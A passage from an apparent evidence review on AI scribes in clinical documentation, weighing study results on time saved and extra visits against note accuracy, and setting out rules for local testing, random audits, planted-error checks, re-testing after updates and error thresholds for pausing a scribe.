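| Time writing notes | 16.0 minutes less | 27.3 minutes less |
| Work outside scheduled hours | No significant change | No significant change |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 1.0 more |

Only about 32 per cent of the clinicians with access are known to have used the scribe that often. Primary-care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of writing, which was more than average.

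The study was not randomised, and clinicians at four of the five health systems chose whether to adopt a scribe. Before statistical adjustment, writing time fell by about seven minutes for adopters and rose by about seven for the others. So roughly half of the estimated saving is an increase that adopters seem to have avoided, and that half is real only if their writing time would have risen without a scribe. The estimate is still plausible, because the randomised trial in Los Angeles also found a saving of about 10 per cent for one of its two scribes.

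If a clinician sees 20 patients in those eight hours, 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient. Topaz and colleagues cite another study that found a saving of 34 seconds per note. One extra minute of checking per note would use up either saving.

The gain in visits is also modest. Adopters had about 27 visits a week, so 0.49 more is roughly one extra visit for every 55. If a scribe left just one more serious error per 55 signed notes than clinicians make on their own, each extra visit would bring an extra serious error, which few patients would consider a good trade. If its notes were safer than clinicians' own, the extra visits would be a pure gain. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of notes, so we can't tell from their study which case is closer to the truth. They did not measure burnout either, and clinicians may value relief from typing beyond the minutes it saves.

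The extra revenue from visits averaged $167 per clinician per month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. The financial case for accepting less accurate notes is weak on these figures.

### Rules for adopting and monitoring a scribe

Some practical rules follow from this evidence, but studies support them to different degrees.

| Rule | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare signed notes, including the review | Reviewers correct some errors and miss others | How to weigh different errors |
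| Test the scribe locally | Error rates vary with the consultations and the recording | How large the test should be |
| Read high-risk fields first | Many serious errors occur there | Whether this order helps reviewers catch more |
| Check a sample of notes against the audio | Transcripts and memory can both be wrong | How many notes to check |
| Test again after updates | Changing the method can greatly increase errors | Which updates need a full test |
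| Decide in advance when to stop | No direct evidence | Where to set the threshold |

A clinic should compare notes that clinicians write themselves with AI drafts that clinicians have reviewed as they ordinarily would on a busy day. Besides meeting the usual conditions for a fair comparison, the clinic should record how long each note took, including the time spent checking it.

Results from elsewhere are a weak substitute for a local test. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four scribes at an Oxford hospital trust, where accuracy varied with the type of clinical work rather than with the product. Fox and colleagues have also published their testing method, which other organisations can run on their own consultations. Using it means sending complete transcripts and notes to two AI companies, so a clinic needs data-protection agreements first. A test with 115 notes would show roughly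 how often a product makes errors, but couldn't reliably distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

Buyers should also ask what a supplier counted to get its figure. Fox and colleagues mention a company that advertised a capture rate of 90.2 per cent but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

For clinicians with little time, Fox and colleagues suggest five things to check:

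- allergies, medication and doses
- examination findings, especially after a telephone call
- the patient's name and sex, if the record did not supply them
- the diagnosis the clinician gave the patient
- tests and treatments that the note records as done.

A Medical Economics interview (2025) about the commentary by Topaz and colleagues also lists dose changes and drugs that the patient should stop taking. The list reflects where errors occur, but no one has shown that checking these items first catches more of them. Clinicians might also skim the rest of the note, so the list is better as a starting point than as a replacement for reading everything.

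Regular audits should use randomly chosen notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes of their own visits. Random selection prevents them from picking the best or worst drafts, but they may still overlook what they missed the first time. A second person could instead compare the audio, the AI draft and the signed note. This would measure how often each type of error occurs in the drafts and what share of those errors remain in the signed notes after review, which are two of the three numbers in the model of remaining harm.

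Small audits can't rule out rare errors. If reviewers find no major error in 60 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, and they would need about 300 notes without a major error to lower that limit to 1 per cent. Keeping audio for audits may also make patients less open. *AI Scribes* cites a survey in which some patients said they might withhold sensitive information if a device were always listening. A clinic could reduce this problem by keeping recordings only for the audit sample, with the patients' consent, and deleting them afterwards.

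Wachter suggests in the interview with Ford that AI systems may need to give wrong answers on purpose occasionally, like the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. This would directly measure how often clinicians catch errors. If they caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably be between 37 and 63 per cent. A planted error in a real note could harm a patient if nobody removed it, so simulated notes are safer.

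Clinics may not know when an AI scribe changes. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they tested. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro propose re-evaluating scribes periodically as suppliers update their models, and the C.D. Howe Institute also recommends regular evaluation. Even a change that looks sensible can go wrong, as it did when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note. A clinic can keep a fixed set of simulated consultations and run them through the scribe after every announced update, and every few months in case of unannounced ones. Because the consultations stay the same, a large change in the error rate probably comes from the product.

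The clinic should choose a stopping threshold before it starts, because people who have come to depend on a scribe may excuse bad results. Suppose it tolerates major errors in 2 per cent of signed notes and checks 100 notes a month. If it pauses the scribe when six or more of those notes have major errors, a scribe at the tolerated rate would be paused in fewer than 2 per cent of months. But if the true rate rose to 5 per cent, the clinic would pause the scribe in only 38 per cent of months. Pausing at four or more would detect that increase in 74 per cent of months, but would also pause a scribe at the tolerated rate in 14 per cent.

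Four faulty notes could therefore lead to a larger check, and six could lead to a pause. A single error should be enough for a pause if it is severe and likely to recur, such as an invented allergy that appears whenever the patient's answer is inaudible. Clinicians must still be able to write their own notes when the scribe is off, so the clinic needs to schedule enough time for this and make sure trainees learn how.
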